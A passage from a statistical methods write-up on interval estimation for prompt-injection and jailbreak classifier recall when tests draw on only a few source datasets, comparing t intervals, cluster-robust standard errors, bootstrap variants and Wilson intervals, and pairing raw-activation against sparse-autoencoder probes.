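When a source has perfect recall, the raw scale is the safer default for average recall, and anyone who reports a log-odds interval should state the constant added to the counts. A logistic model with a random effect for each source uses the counts directly and needs no constant, but it assumes a shape for the distribution of log-odds. Analysts should not drop the perfect source, because that selects sources by their results.

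### Sources with unequal variances

The textbook derivation of the t interval assumes that all observations have the same variance. Source-level results don't, partly because a recall based on 400 items is noisier than one based on 10,000. Ibragimov and Müller (2010) proposed the t test on cluster-level estimates for this situation, relying on a theorem by Bakirov and Székely. The theorem shows that for independent normal variables with a common mean, a two-sided t test of that mean at any level up to about 8% rejects a true hypothesis no more often than its nominal level, even if the variances differ. The 95% interval therefore has at least 95% coverage.

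An extreme case shows why the guarantee holds only at high confidence levels. Suppose every source-level result but one equals the true mean exactly, and the remaining one differs from it by $x$. Then $\bar r$ misses the true mean by $x/G$. The standard error $s/\sqrt G$ is $|x|/G$, so the error is always exactly one standard error. The 95% multiplier is never below 1.96, so a 95% interval always contains the true mean. A 50% interval from six sources has a multiplier of only 0.73, so it would never contain the true mean.

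The theorem requires the source-level results to be independent and normal around a common value. Ibragimov and Müller get normality from a central limit theorem within each cluster, which works if the dependence between items fades as the cluster grows. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, object that this condition fails even in the simplest random-effects model, where all members of a cluster share a common shock. Test sources fit that model well. More HarmBench items would bring the observed recall closer to the true recall on HarmBench, but that may be 30 points from the average over sources. However large the datasets are, the t interval is therefore valid only if true performance is roughly normal over the population of sources, and six values are too few to check that.

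Unequal variances are a minor concern in this example. HarmBench has the largest item-level variance of the six sources, at 6 squared points, compared with a total variance of 448. The theorem is more useful when some sources are tiny. For example, a source with 20 items and a recall of 75% has an item-level variance of 94 squared points.

### Cluster-robust standard errors for a pooled figure

Statistical software mostly takes the other route. It computes a pooled estimate over all items and attaches a cluster-robust standard error to it. There are four common versions, which differ in how they correct for a small number of clusters. Let $w_g$ be the share of all items that come from source $g$, $\bar r_w = \sum w_g r_g$ the pooled recall, and $d_g = r_g - \bar r_w$. For a plain average the general regression formulas reduce to these:

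| Estimator | Estimated variance | Standard error, pooled recall | Standard error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CR0 | $\sum w_g^2 d_g^2$ | 2.9 | 7.9 |
| CR1 | $\frac{G}{G-1}\sum w_g^2 d_g^2$ | 3.2 | 8.6 |
| CR2 | $\sum w_g^2 d_g^2/(1-w_g)$ | 3.6 | 8.6 |
| CR3 | $\frac{G-1}{G}\sum w_g^2 d_g^2/(1-w_g)^2$ | 4.2 | 8.6 |

CR0, the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for language-model evaluations, has no correction. It tends to be too small because the deviations $d_g$ are measured from an average calculated from the same sources. CR1 compensates by multiplying CR0 by a single factor. MacKinnon and colleagues call it CV1 and describe it as by far the most widely used version.

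A single factor is not enough when one source is much larger than the rest, because a large source pulls the average towards itself. Mosscap's recall is 4.0 points above the pooled figure, but it is 7.1 points above the pooled figure for the other five sources. In general,

$$\frac{d_g}{1-w_g} = r_g - \bar r_{-g},$$

where $\bar r_{-g}$ is the pooled recall without source $g$. Bell and McCaffrey introduced CR2 and CR3 in 2002 to correct each source separately. CR2 replaces the square of the small distance (4.0 × 4.0 for Mosscap) with the product of the two distances (4.0 × 7.1). This makes the variance estimate exactly unbiased if the items are in fact independent and equally variable.

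CR3 uses the square of the large distance (7.1 × 7.1). It is the same as the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each source left out in turn and measures how much it moves:

$$\text{CR3} = \frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g(\bar r_{-g} - \bar r_w)^2.$$

The six leave-one-out figures range from 72.3% without Mosscap to 78.4% without LLMail. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest reporting such figures in any case, to show which clusters the result depends on. They also cite simulations in which CR3 usually gives the most reliable tests, though they are sometimes too cautious.

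*Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (Pesaran and Xie, 2026) derives an exact formula for the bias of the uncorrected estimate and subtracts an estimate of that bias. The remaining bias, relative to the true variance, shrinks with $1/G^2$ instead of $1/G$. For the pooled recall, this correction gives a standard error of 3.5 points.

With equal weights, CR1, CR2 and CR3 all reduce to $s/\sqrt G$, the standard error of the source-level t interval, so the choice between them matters only if the weights differ.

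### Item weighting against equal weighting

The pooled recall is less precise than the equal-weight mean, even though all its calculated standard errors are less than half of the equal-weight mean's 8.6 points. If recall has a standard deviation of 21 points across sources, the true standard error of the pooled recall is about 13 points.

The effective number of sources, $1/\sum w_g^2$, is 2.6 here. This is the number of equally large sources that would average out between-source variation equally well. The estimated standard errors are small because the recalls for the two largest sources, LLMail and Mosscap, happen to be close. If the standard deviation is 21 points, the recalls for two random sources would typically differ by about 30 points.

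The variance estimate here is low more because of bad luck than bias. If recall has the same variance for every source and is unrelated to source size, then over repeated draws of sources with these weights, CR0 averages 52% of the true variance, CR1 63%, CR2 91% and CR3 134%. CR2 is therefore nearly unbiased, but about one study in five would still produce an estimate as far below the truth as this one, and correcting for bias can't prevent that.

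*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) caps its test sets at about 2,000 items each. Nine of its collections contain malicious items, with between 203 and 2,000 in each, and the effective number of sources is 6.4. The same cap would raise the effective number of sources for Fomin's six datasets from 2.6 to 4.6 while barely reducing item-level precision.

The two averages also estimate different quantities. The pooled average applies to a mixture that is 43% LLMail and 44% Mosscap, which is unlikely to resemble any operator's traffic. An operator who knows the mix of attacks in real traffic could use those shares as the $w_g$, and the formulas in the table would still apply.

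Without such knowledge, there is a statistical argument for equal weighting. If $\tau$ is the same for all sources, the weights that give the most precise average are proportional to $1/(\tau^2 + \text{item-level variance})$. For these six sources, the largest of those weights exceeds the smallest by only 1.4%. But an equally weighted average depends on how the data are divided into sources. If Fomin had not merged Gandalf into Mosscap, password extraction would make up two sevenths of the average instead of one sixth.

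### Satterthwaite degrees of freedom

The multiplier for a pooled figure needs a correction too. With $G-1$ degrees of freedom, the t distribution describes a variance estimate that is the average of $G-1$ independent squared normal errors. When sources are unequal, the estimate is a weighted sum $\sum_j \lambda_j z_j^2$ of such squares, and a few terms may dominate it. Satterthwaite's approximation chooses the degrees of freedom $K$ so that the relative variability comes out right:

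$$K = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j \lambda_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

For six equally weighted sources with equal variances, five of the $\lambda_j$ are equal and the sixth is zero, so $K = 5$. If one $\lambda_j$ dominates, $K$ is close to 1.

The $\lambda_j$ depend on an assumption about how the items are correlated. Bell and McCaffrey assumed independent items with equal variances, while Imbens and Kolesár later allowed a common correlation within clusters. For CR2 and the six attack datasets, Bell and McCaffrey's assumption gives $K = 1.6$. If variation between sources is much larger than item-level noise, as it is here, $K$ is 1.1. The multiplier is then a little over 10, and the interval for pooled recall is 75.4% ± 38 points, compared with ±22 points for the equal-weight mean.

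A simpler correction uses $G^* - 1$ degrees of freedom, where $G^*$ is an effective number of clusters that also takes correlation into account. In the version that Pesaran and Xie give,

$$G^* = \frac{\bigl(\sum_g a_g\bigr)^2}{\sum_g a_g^2},$$

with $a_g$ the variance that source $g$ contributes. For independent items $a_g$ is proportional to the source's size, and $G^*$ is the 2.6 from above. For strongly correlated items it is proportional to the square of the size, and $G^*$ falls to 2.05. Subtracting one gives 1.6 and 1.05, almost the same as Satterthwaite's values.

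Few people make this correction. With these six weights, if recall is normally distributed across sources and unrelated to source size, a nominal 95% interval for the pooled figure has only about 60% coverage using CR0 and a multiplier of 1.96. Coverage rises to about 70% with CR1 and a multiplier of 2.57, and to about 80% with CR3 and the same multiplier.

### Simulated rejection rates

Econometricians usually check these methods by testing a true hypothesis at the 5% level many times and counting how often the test rejects it. A rejection rate of 15% corresponds to 85% coverage.

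*Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports the simulation that most closely matches averaging over a few sources. It compares the mean of one to five treated units with the mean of 100 untreated units, using a robust standard error and the multiplier 1.96. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the treated units, so they correspond to the sources. All outcomes are normal with the same variance, which is a favourable case.

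| Treated units | Rejection rate at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 15% |

For a plain average of five equally weighted sources, a nominal 95% interval using the CR0 standard error and 1.96 also misses the true mean 15% of the time. The source-level t interval would be exact in that setting.

Real data tend to be harder. In *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026) took survey data on women's earnings in American states, assigned an imaginary law to some of the states in certain years, and tested whether it had an effect. With eight states, tests using the default standard errors of a popular estimator wrongly found an effect in 18% to 30% of runs, depending on how many states were treated. Tests using jackknife standard errors did so in 4% to 9%. When only two states were treated, adding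 untreated states raised the error rates, which reached 38% for the default and 16% for the jackknife with 32 states in total. The exact rates don't carry over to classifier tests, because comparing changes over time is more complicated than estimating an average, but the jackknife probably still has an advantage there when a few clusters matter most.

Pesaran and Xie give an example in which the bias can go in either direction. It has ten treated clusters, nine with 20 members and one with 200. The usual estimate overstates the relevant variance component by 12% if outcomes are correlated only within the small clusters. It understates that component by 72% if outcomes are correlated only within the large cluster, and by 65% if they are equally correlated within all ten. A classifier test with one huge dataset most resembles the last case.

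Their own correction did well in simulations with 50 equally large clusters, with rejection rates between 4.5% and 5.7%, but CR1 also did fairly well, at 4.7% to 7.3%. Most classifier tests are also far from having 50 equal clusters. The correction was less reliable in their designs with only two treated clusters. It can produce a negative variance estimate when very few clusters are treated, though this was rare in the simulations.

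According to MacKinnon and colleagues, no particular number of clusters is enough in every case. CR1 with $G-1$ degrees of freedom can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favourable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavourable ones. Its reliability depends mostly on how much the clusters differ, in size or otherwise. In their example, 25 large clusters plus 15 tiny ones behave like 25 clusters, while five large clusters plus 15 tiny ones behave like five. By the same reasoning, the six attack datasets behave like little more than two clusters if one pools their items.

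### Where these methods fail

With two sources, the t interval is valid but useless. For the two recalls that Wu and Maslowski measured with Phi-4-mini, 17.4% and 48.1%, the interval for average recall is 33% ± 195 points. With three sources, the half-width is still about 2.5 standard deviations, so the interval is informative only when the results agree closely. Three sources can easily agree closely by chance, and the interval accounts for that only if source-level results are normally distributed.

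When one source dominates a pooled estimate, adding more sources may not make the standard error reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster holds half of the sample. The rejection rate of tests using CR1 rises with the number of clusters and approaches 50% with 201 clusters. This case is realistic in economics, because about half of all American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Tests using any of the cluster-robust estimators reject too often in such data, though the problem is much smaller with CR3. Weighting sources equally removes the problem but changes the quantity being estimated.

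Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, study cluster sizes with a distribution so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite. As the number of clusters grows, the largest cluster's share of the sample shrinks, but its share of the error in the pooled average does not become negligible. If items within a cluster are correlated, the pooled average is not approximately normal, even in very large samples. For three increasingly heavy tails, a nominal 5% test with the multiplier 1.96 rejects 5.3%, 8.7% and 25% of the time. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole clusters, also fails in these cases.

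The standard theory they criticize requires the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the total number of items, to go to zero as the sample grows. This ratio was at least 1,000 in five of 31 articles from two leading economics journals, and it is about 4,400 for the six attack datasets. One of their two remedies reweights the clusters by size, which changes the quantity being estimated, as equal weighting does here.

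Heavy tails in the source-level results are less harmful. Recall is bounded, so its variance is finite. Log-odds can take extreme values, but if these are equally likely in both directions, the results often behave as if they had normal errors with unequal variances. Bakirov and Székely's theorem then applies, and the t interval is too wide rather than too narrow.

Strong skew is worse, and it affects every method in this section. Suppose a classifier catches about 99% of attacks from nine in ten sources and almost none from the rest, so its average recall is about 89%. A random sample of six sources has a 53% chance ($0.9^6$) of including none that the classifier fails on. All six recalls are then close to 99%, and the interval is very narrow and lies entirely above the true average. Coverage is therefore at most 47% with six sources and 88% with 20. Changing the weights, the scale or the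 version of the standard error can't raise these limits, because a sample that misses the bad sources contains no evidence of them.

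## Bootstrapping whole sources

The t interval requires a result from every source, but eleven of Fomin's 17 sources have no AUC of their own. A cluster-robust standard error requires a formula that suits the metric, and there is no simple one for F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious). When neither method works, analysts often use the bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from their existing data, recomputing the metric on each, and measuring how much it varies.

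### The algorithms

The cluster bootstrap works as follows:

1. Draw G sources at random, with replacement, from the G sources in the test. Some sources will come up more than once and others not at all.
2. Combine all the items from the drawn sources. A source that came up twice contributes its items twice.
3. Compute the metric on this resample.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 values is the bootstrap standard error. The range between their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles is the percentile interval.

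After drawing sources, the hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the items within them. For each drawn source with $n_i$ items, it draws $n_i$ items with replacement, making a new draw each time the same source comes up.

After a leave-one-source-out evaluation, the bootstrap should resample the held-out predictions without retraining the classifiers. A resample can contain the same source more than once, so retraining on it could put a copy of the held-out source in the training data.

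A bootstrap can also keep every source and resample only the items. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) explains how to choose what to resample, using students in schools as an example. Resampling only schools suits a study that picked schools at random and observed every student in them. Resampling only students suits a study with a fixed set of schools and a random sample of students in each. Resampling both suits a study that sampled both.

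For the six attack datasets, resampling items within each source gives an interval for average recall of about 72% to 74%, which matches the formula for a fixed list of sources. Resampling all 23,120 items as a single pool reproduces the pooled interval of 75.4% ± 0.6 points. Every pooled resample contains about 400 HarmBench items and about 10,000 from LLMail, so the mix of sources hardly changes, and the interval can't reflect how much the result depends on which sources the test included, however many resamples we draw. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, faces the same problem with language models that give many answers to each prompt, so he treats the prompt cluster rather than the single answer as the unit of inference.

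### Why few sources defeat the method

Resampling whole sources addresses the right kind of uncertainty, but six sources allow only a limited number of distinct resamples. Ignoring order, G sources have $\binom{2G-1}{G}$ distinct resamples, which is 462 for six, so ten thousand random draws only repeat these 462.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives two reasons why the percentile interval for a mean is too narrow in small samples. First, resamples come from the observed values, whose variance around their own mean is $\frac{1}{G}\sum(r_i-\bar r)^2$. The usual estimate divides by $G-1$, so the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$. Second, the percentile limits are about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the mean, whereas a t interval uses a larger multiplier.

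| Sources | Distinct resamples | Bootstrap SE relative to $s/\sqrt G$ | Width of t interval relative to percentile interval | Coverage of percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.82 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.89 | 1.6 | 85% |
| 6 | 462 | 0.91 | 1.4 | 87% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.95 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 20 | 69 billion | 0.97 | 1.1 | 93% |

The last two columns are approximate and assume source-level results are normally distributed. For the six attack datasets, the bootstrap standard error of average recall is 7.9 points instead of 8.6. The percentile interval, taken over all 46,656 equally likely sequences of six draws, is 58% to 88%, compared with 51% to 95% for the t interval.

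A more basic limit is that every resampled mean lies between the lowest and highest source-level results. With three sources, there is a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of drawing the worst source three times, and the same chance for the best. Both exceed 2.5%, so the 95% percentile interval runs from the lowest result to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three results fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if results are distributed symmetrically.

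The range from the lowest to the highest of G results contains the centre of a symmetric distribution with probability $1 - 2^{1-G}$, which is 93.75% for five sources. With five or fewer sources, therefore, no percentile interval for the mean can reach 95% coverage in such a population, even at a nominal confidence level of 99.9%.

No resample can contain a source worse than the worst one in the test, which matters most when computing an interval for the lowest recall. HarmBench appears in two thirds of the resamples, and in each of these the lowest recall is 42.8%. The percentile interval for the minimum would therefore be 42.8% to 71.4%, which excludes any recall below HarmBench's. Hesterberg notes that the bootstrap fails altogether for the sample maximum, and the same is true of the minimum.

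*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resamples five datasets to get intervals for the correlations between warning signs and estimation error. All the intervals exclude zero, but the paper warns that they are narrow because the five results are similar, which is not evidence of a large effective sample. It relies instead on whether the result holds when each dataset is left out in turn, which seems wise.

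*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found a similar decline in coverage on real benchmark results. Nominal 95% cluster-bootstrap intervals had 97% coverage with 50 question templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. Coverage fell to zero when all the tasks came from one code repository.

Resampling the sources in separate groups makes the problem worse. Resampling Fomin's six malicious, five benign and six mixed sources separately keeps the number of each kind fixed, but the bias in the standard error then depends on the five or six sources in each group, not on the total of 17. Hesterberg once taught British government analysts whose survey had two people in each group, which makes the bootstrap standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}$.

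Without such groups, some resamples may have no value for the metric. Wu and Maslowski's three datasets include one with only attacks and one with only benign prompts. A resample made up of three copies of either one has no AUC, and this happens 7% of the time. The usual solution is to discard those resamples, though this changes what the remaining ones represent.

### Sources of unequal size

The cluster bootstrap also has a problem with pooled metrics. MacKinnon and colleagues point out that the number of items varies between resamples, since a large cluster may be drawn several times or not at all. For the attack datasets, the number of items ranges from 2,400 (HarmBench drawn six times) to 60,684 (Mosscap drawn six times). About 9% of resamples contain neither LLMail nor Mosscap, the two sources that dominate the pooled recall.

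MacKinnon and colleagues endorse looking at the whole bootstrap distribution. A distribution with more than one peak is probably a poor approximation, and can occur when one or two clusters are very different from the rest. For linear regressions they prefer the wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every cluster in every resample and multiplies each cluster's deviations from the fitted model by a random +1 or −1. This keeps the cluster sizes fixed, which helps when they are unequal, but it doesn't create more clusters. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies a wild cluster bootstrap to AI leaderboards, using 12 code repositories as clusters in one case and three categories of customer issue in another. It treats the results as stress tests because there are so few clusters.

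### Perfect scores and pseudo-counts

The percentile bootstrap also fails when a good classifier makes no errors in a test, even when the items are independent. Every resample is then free of errors too, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. With a true recall of 95%, a classifier has only a 40% chance of making at least one error on 10 texts. Anglin found 38% coverage for the percentile bootstrap in that case, and 66% with 20 texts.

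Anglin's remedy is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data before resampling. These pseudo-counts ensure that some resamples contain an error. In simulations with independent texts, adding them kept coverage at or above 95% at every sample size and recall tested. Adding two of each overcorrected, and coverage sometimes dropped as low as 25% in small samples when true recall was 90% or 95%.

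For grouped data, Anglin adds an imaginary person who wrote two texts, one the classifier gets right and one it gets wrong. For F1, the imaginary person instead contributes one true positive, one false positive, one true negative and one false negative. The cluster or hierarchical bootstrap then runs as usual and sometimes draws the imaginary person.

This is harder to adapt to large sources. Adding two imaginary items to 23,120 real ones makes no visible difference to pooled recall, but if every source has equal weight, adding an imaginary source with 50% recall has a large effect. For the attack datasets, it lowers the centre of the interval by 3 points and makes the interval slightly narrower, because the bootstrap now draws from seven sources. For the system-prompt leakage detector, which has near-perfect recall on four attack families, it changes the percentile interval from 99.9%–100%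 to 70%–100%. The wider interval is much more believable for four sources, but its lower end depends almost entirely on the arbitrary choice of 50%.

### Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals

For recall and other proportions, one can avoid resampling. The Wilson interval stays between 0% and 100% and works well near the ends. Anglin adapts it to grouped data by replacing the number of items with an adjusted effective sample size:

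$$n^* = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\widehat{\text{Var}}(\hat p)}\left(\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\right)^2.$$

The first factor is the ordinary effective sample size, and the second builds in the t multiplier. With $z = 1.96$, the interval is

$$\frac{n^*\hat p + z^2/2}{n^* + z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n^*\hat p(1-\hat p) + z^2/4}}{n^* + z^2}.$$

The Agresti–Coull interval is a simpler version that adds two successes and two failures to the $n^*$ items and then applies the ordinary formula for a proportion.

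The equal-weight average of the six recalls has a variance of 75 squared percentage points, which corresponds to 26 independent items. The second factor reduces that number to 15. Both intervals are then 48% to 89%, which is lower than the t interval because the formulas pull the estimate towards 50%.

If the classifier is right on every item from every source, the variance estimate is zero and $n^*$ is undefined. A cautious substitute is to count each source as a single item that the classifier gets entirely right or entirely wrong. The Wilson interval for four perfect sources then has a lower limit of 51%. The interval is narrower with more clusters. In one of Nadaf's experiments, a model gave no misaligned answers on any of 83 prompt clusters, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 4.4% for the rate of misaligned answers.

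### Anglin's simulations with grouped texts

Anglin compared these methods on a simulated population of 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The classifier's probability of being right varied between people, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each simulated study drew between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. Anglin ran 1,000 studies for each number of people and used 1,000 resamples for each bootstrap interval.

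| 95% interval | Coverage, about 3 texts per person | Coverage, about 30 texts per person |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap | too low | never 95%; under 90% with fewer than 20 people |
| Cluster bootstrap, pseudo-person | around 95% | 91.7% with 20 people |
| Hierarchical bootstrap, pseudo-person | above 95% | 94.7% with 20 people |
| Agresti–Coull, fully adjusted | around 95% | 94.7% with 20 people |
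| Wilson, fully adjusted | around 95% | approximately right |

With 30 texts per person, the unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval had only about 65% coverage. The fully adjusted version had the best coverage, but it was wider than the other intervals when there were fewer than 10 people. Anglin recommends the adjusted Wilson or Agresti–Coull interval for proportions when people contribute many texts, and the hierarchical bootstrap with a pseudo-person for metrics such as F1. With about three texts per person, the cluster bootstrap with a pseudo-person is narrower and accurate enough.

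It would be easy to conclude that the hierarchical bootstrap is the right choice for safety classifiers, which usually have far more than 30 items per source. But its advantage in these simulations comes from counting item-level noise twice. The observed recalls already contain that noise, and resampling the items adds it again. With $m$ items per source, the expected bootstrap variance of the average, divided by the true variance, is

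$$\frac{G-1}{G} + \frac{m-1}{m}\cdot\frac{v/m}{\tau^2 + v/m}.$$

The first term alone is the ratio for the cluster bootstrap. The second is the double counting.

With 20 people and Anglin's values for $\tau$ and $v$, the ratio is 1.43 for 3 texts per person. The standard error is then 20% too large, which explains why the hierarchical version's interval is too wide with few texts. For 30 texts per person, the ratio is 1.15 and the standard error is 7% too large. Multiplying 1.96 by 1.07 gives 2.10, almost exactly the t multiplier for 20 people, so the double counting happens to offset the error from using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier. With five people, the t multiplier is 2.78, and the double counting makes up for only part of the difference.

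With 1,000 texts per person, the ratio is 0.96, barely above the cluster bootstrap's 0.95. The two methods also differ little on large datasets. For the six attack datasets, they give the same standard error to the nearest tenth of a point, and both estimates are too small.

The double counting is a good reason to avoid the hierarchical bootstrap when sources are small, even if the items are a sample. This departs from the usual advice, which is to resample the way the study sampled. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) also recommends against the hierarchical bootstrap, for the related reason that it can draw the same item twice. Two copies of an item agree perfectly, which inflates estimates of the intraclass correlation, especially in small clusters.

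Even a wider interval may still be too narrow. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) uses a hierarchical bootstrap for comparisons based on five pairings of language models, and its intervals are about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling conversations alone. The wider intervals are an improvement, but with five clusters, a t interval might be up to 1.6 times as wide as the hierarchical bootstrap interval.

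### Expanded percentiles, BCa and the bootstrap-t

The simplest correction for narrowness is to use more extreme percentiles. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval replaces the 2.5th percentile with the one at

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{G}{G-1}}\;t_{G-1}\right),$$

and the 97.5th with its mirror image. This is 0.1% for five sources, 0.24% for six and 1.6% for 20. The correction also applies to metrics with no standard error formula. In Hesterberg's simulations it improved coverage considerably, but coverage was still poor with samples of five.

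The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) also shifts the percentiles, but it bases the shifts on how many resampled values are below the original estimate and on skewness, which is estimated by leaving out each source in turn. Neither adjustment corrects for the small number of sources. For the attack datasets, BCa moves both ends of the percentile interval down by about a point and leaves its width almost unchanged.

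The bootstrap-t is more ambitious. For each resample one computes

$$t^* = \frac{\bar r^* - \bar r}{\text{SE}^*},$$

where $\bar r^*$ is the resample's average and $\text{SE}^*$ its standard error. The percentiles of $t^*$ then replace the multipliers from the t distribution, with the upper percentile giving the lower end of the interval and vice versa. Hesterberg found that it did extremely well for normal populations even in very small samples, and better than any of the other intervals for a strongly skewed one.

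The bootstrap-t requires a standard error for every resample. For an average of source-level results, this is $s^*/\sqrt G$, where $s^*$ is the standard deviation of the resampled results and $G$ is the number of sources. A pooled AUC or F1 may require a second bootstrap inside each resample. With 10,000 outer resamples and 200 inner resamples for each, the metric must be computed about two million times.

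| Method, six attack datasets | 95% interval for average recall |
|---|---|
| Percentile | 58% to 88% |
| BCa | about 57% to 87% |
| Expanded percentile | 51% to 93% |
| Bootstrap-t | 44% to 94% |
| Wilson, adjusted | 48% to 89% |
| t interval | 51% to 95% |

The bootstrap-t interval extends furthest down because the recalls are slightly skewed towards low values. A sample from a population skewed this way may well have missed some of the worst sources. If it has, its average recall is too high and its standard error too small. Extending the interval further down is therefore sensible, but six values are too few to show how skewed the population is.

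With three sources, the bootstrap-t fails because its interval extends infinitely in both directions. A resample has a 3.7% chance of containing three copies of the worst source, which makes its standard error zero and $t^*$ minus infinity. Three copies of the best source are equally likely and make $t^*$ plus infinity. With four or five sources the limits are finite, but they can be enormous if two of the results are nearly equal, because resamples made up mostly of those two have tiny standard errors.

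### How many sources each version needs

These are reasonable minimums for sources with hundreds of items or more, though there is no sharp threshold. Below these minimums, the interval should appear only alongside a t interval or another method that accounts for the small number of sources.

| Version | Not alone below | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap, percentile or BCa | 20 sources | coverage is only about 90% with 10 normal results |
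| Hierarchical bootstrap | 20 sources | large sources make it equivalent to the cluster bootstrap |
| Either one with a pseudo-source | 20 sources | the addition corrects for perfect scores, not for few sources |
| Expanded percentile | 10 sources | coverage is still poor at five |
| Bootstrap-t | 10 sources | the limits depend on a few unusual resamples |
| Adjusted Wilson or Agresti–Coull | 5 sources | Anglin tested nothing smaller |

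These numbers apply when the sources are roughly equal and there is little skew. For an exponential population, which is strongly skewed, Hesterberg calculated how large a sample must be for an interval's chance of missing the true value on each side to be within 10% of nominal. The bootstrap-t needs about 100 observations, the percentile interval about 2,400 and the ordinary t interval about 4,800. Few tests of safety classifiers have 100 sources, and none has 2,400.

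## Comparing two classifiers on the same few sources

A handful of sources can be enough to show that one classifier outperforms another, even when they are too few to estimate either classifier's average performance precisely. Testing both on the same sources largely removes the effect of source difficulty from the comparison, because a hard source lowers both results.

Write the results of classifiers A and B on source $i$ as

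$$r_{Ai} = \mu_A + b_i + e_{Ai}, \qquad r_{Bi} = \mu_B + b_i + e_{Bi}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the difficulty of the source, which affects both classifiers equally, and the $e$ terms are whatever is peculiar to one classifier on that source. Subtracting gives

$$d_i = r_{Ai} - r_{Bi} = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (e_{Ai} - e_{Bi}),$$

and $b_i$ is gone. The G differences are now the data. Their mean estimates A's average advantage, and the t interval applies to them just as it does to the recalls of a single classifier. Pairing does not remove the $e$ terms. If A is much better on emails and B is much better on password extraction, the differences vary a lot and the interval is wide.

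### Raw activations against sparse-autoencoder features

Fomin trained one Llama probe on raw activations and another on sparse-autoencoder (SAE) features, and published the accuracy of both on each held-out dataset at a threshold of 0.5:

| Held-out source | Kind | Raw | SAE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | mixed | 63.1 | 26.1 | +37.0 |
| Mosscap | malicious | 79.4 | 65.2 | +14.2 |
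| Yanismiraoui | malicious | 55.8 | 41.9 | +13.9 |
| LLMail | malicious | 71.4 | 58.4 | +13.0 |
| HarmBench | malicious | 42.8 | 36.2 | +6.6 |
| 10k_prompts | benign | 92.4 | 89.1 | +3.3 |
| qualifire | mixed | 77.8 | 76.5 | +1.3 |
| safeguard | mixed | 96.7 | 95.7 | +1.0 |
| Dolly | benign | 99.6 | 99.8 | −0.2 |
| OpenOrca | benign | 98.0 | 98.3 | −0.3 |
| softAge | benign | 95.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |
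| InjecAgent | malicious | 98.9 | 100.0 | −1.1 |
| AdvBench | malicious | 90.8 | 92.9 | −2.1 |
| WildJailbreak | mixed | 78.6 | 80.7 | −2.1 |
| deepset | mixed | 77.7 | 80.6 | −2.9 |
| Enron | benign | 82.6 | 85.7 | −3.1 |
| jayavibhav | mixed | 69.1 | 76.6 | −7.5 |

The mean difference is 4.1 points in favour of the raw probe, with a standard deviation of 10.6. The standard error is therefore 2.6 points, and the 95% t interval runs from −1.3 to +9.6. The raw probe does better on eight of the 17 datasets and worse on nine.

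Because the two columns have a correlation of 0.92, pairing them by source narrows the interval to ±5.4 points, compared with about ±14 if they are treated as results from two separate sets of 17 sources. An unpaired comparison would need about seven times as many sources to be as precise.

BIPIA alone accounts for 61% of the squared deviations. Without it, the mean difference falls to 2.1 points, with an interval from −1.4 to +5.6. BIPIA is 95% malicious, so the SAE probe must have missed most of its attacks at that threshold. Calibration may explain some of this, since the best threshold differs so much between datasets, but there is no good reason to drop BIPIA, because the probe's failure on one of 17 sources is itself a finding.

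The mean also depends on the mix of sources. On the six malicious datasets the raw probe leads by 7.4 points on average, and on the five benign ones it trails by 0.2 points. A small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference. On Dolly the gap is 0.2 points, but the raw probe raises twice as many false alarms.

The published intervals for the pooled AUC suggest a much clearer result, because the raw probe's (0.911 to 0.915) is far above the SAE probe's (0.836 to 0.841). The contrast arises mainly from analysing items rather than sources. The metric may also contribute, since the SAE probe could be worse at ranking items across datasets without being much worse at a threshold of 0.5. But accuracy also differs clearly when weighted by items, by 7.3 points, and an item-level interval for that difference would be no wider than about ±0.4 points. BIPIA supplies 5.3 of those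 7.3 points, because it is also the largest dataset. Item-level intervals cover only new items from the same sources, on which the raw probe would almost certainly win again.

The raw-activation probe uses layer 31 of the model and the SAE probe uses layer 27, but a raw probe on layer 27 did slightly better than the one on layer 31, so the choice of layer probably does not explain the raw probe's lead. On Gemma-3-27B the order reverses, with a weighted accuracy of 76.2% for the SAE probe and 68.3% for the raw probe, so Fomin treats the raw probe's advantage as specific to Llama.

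### The sign test

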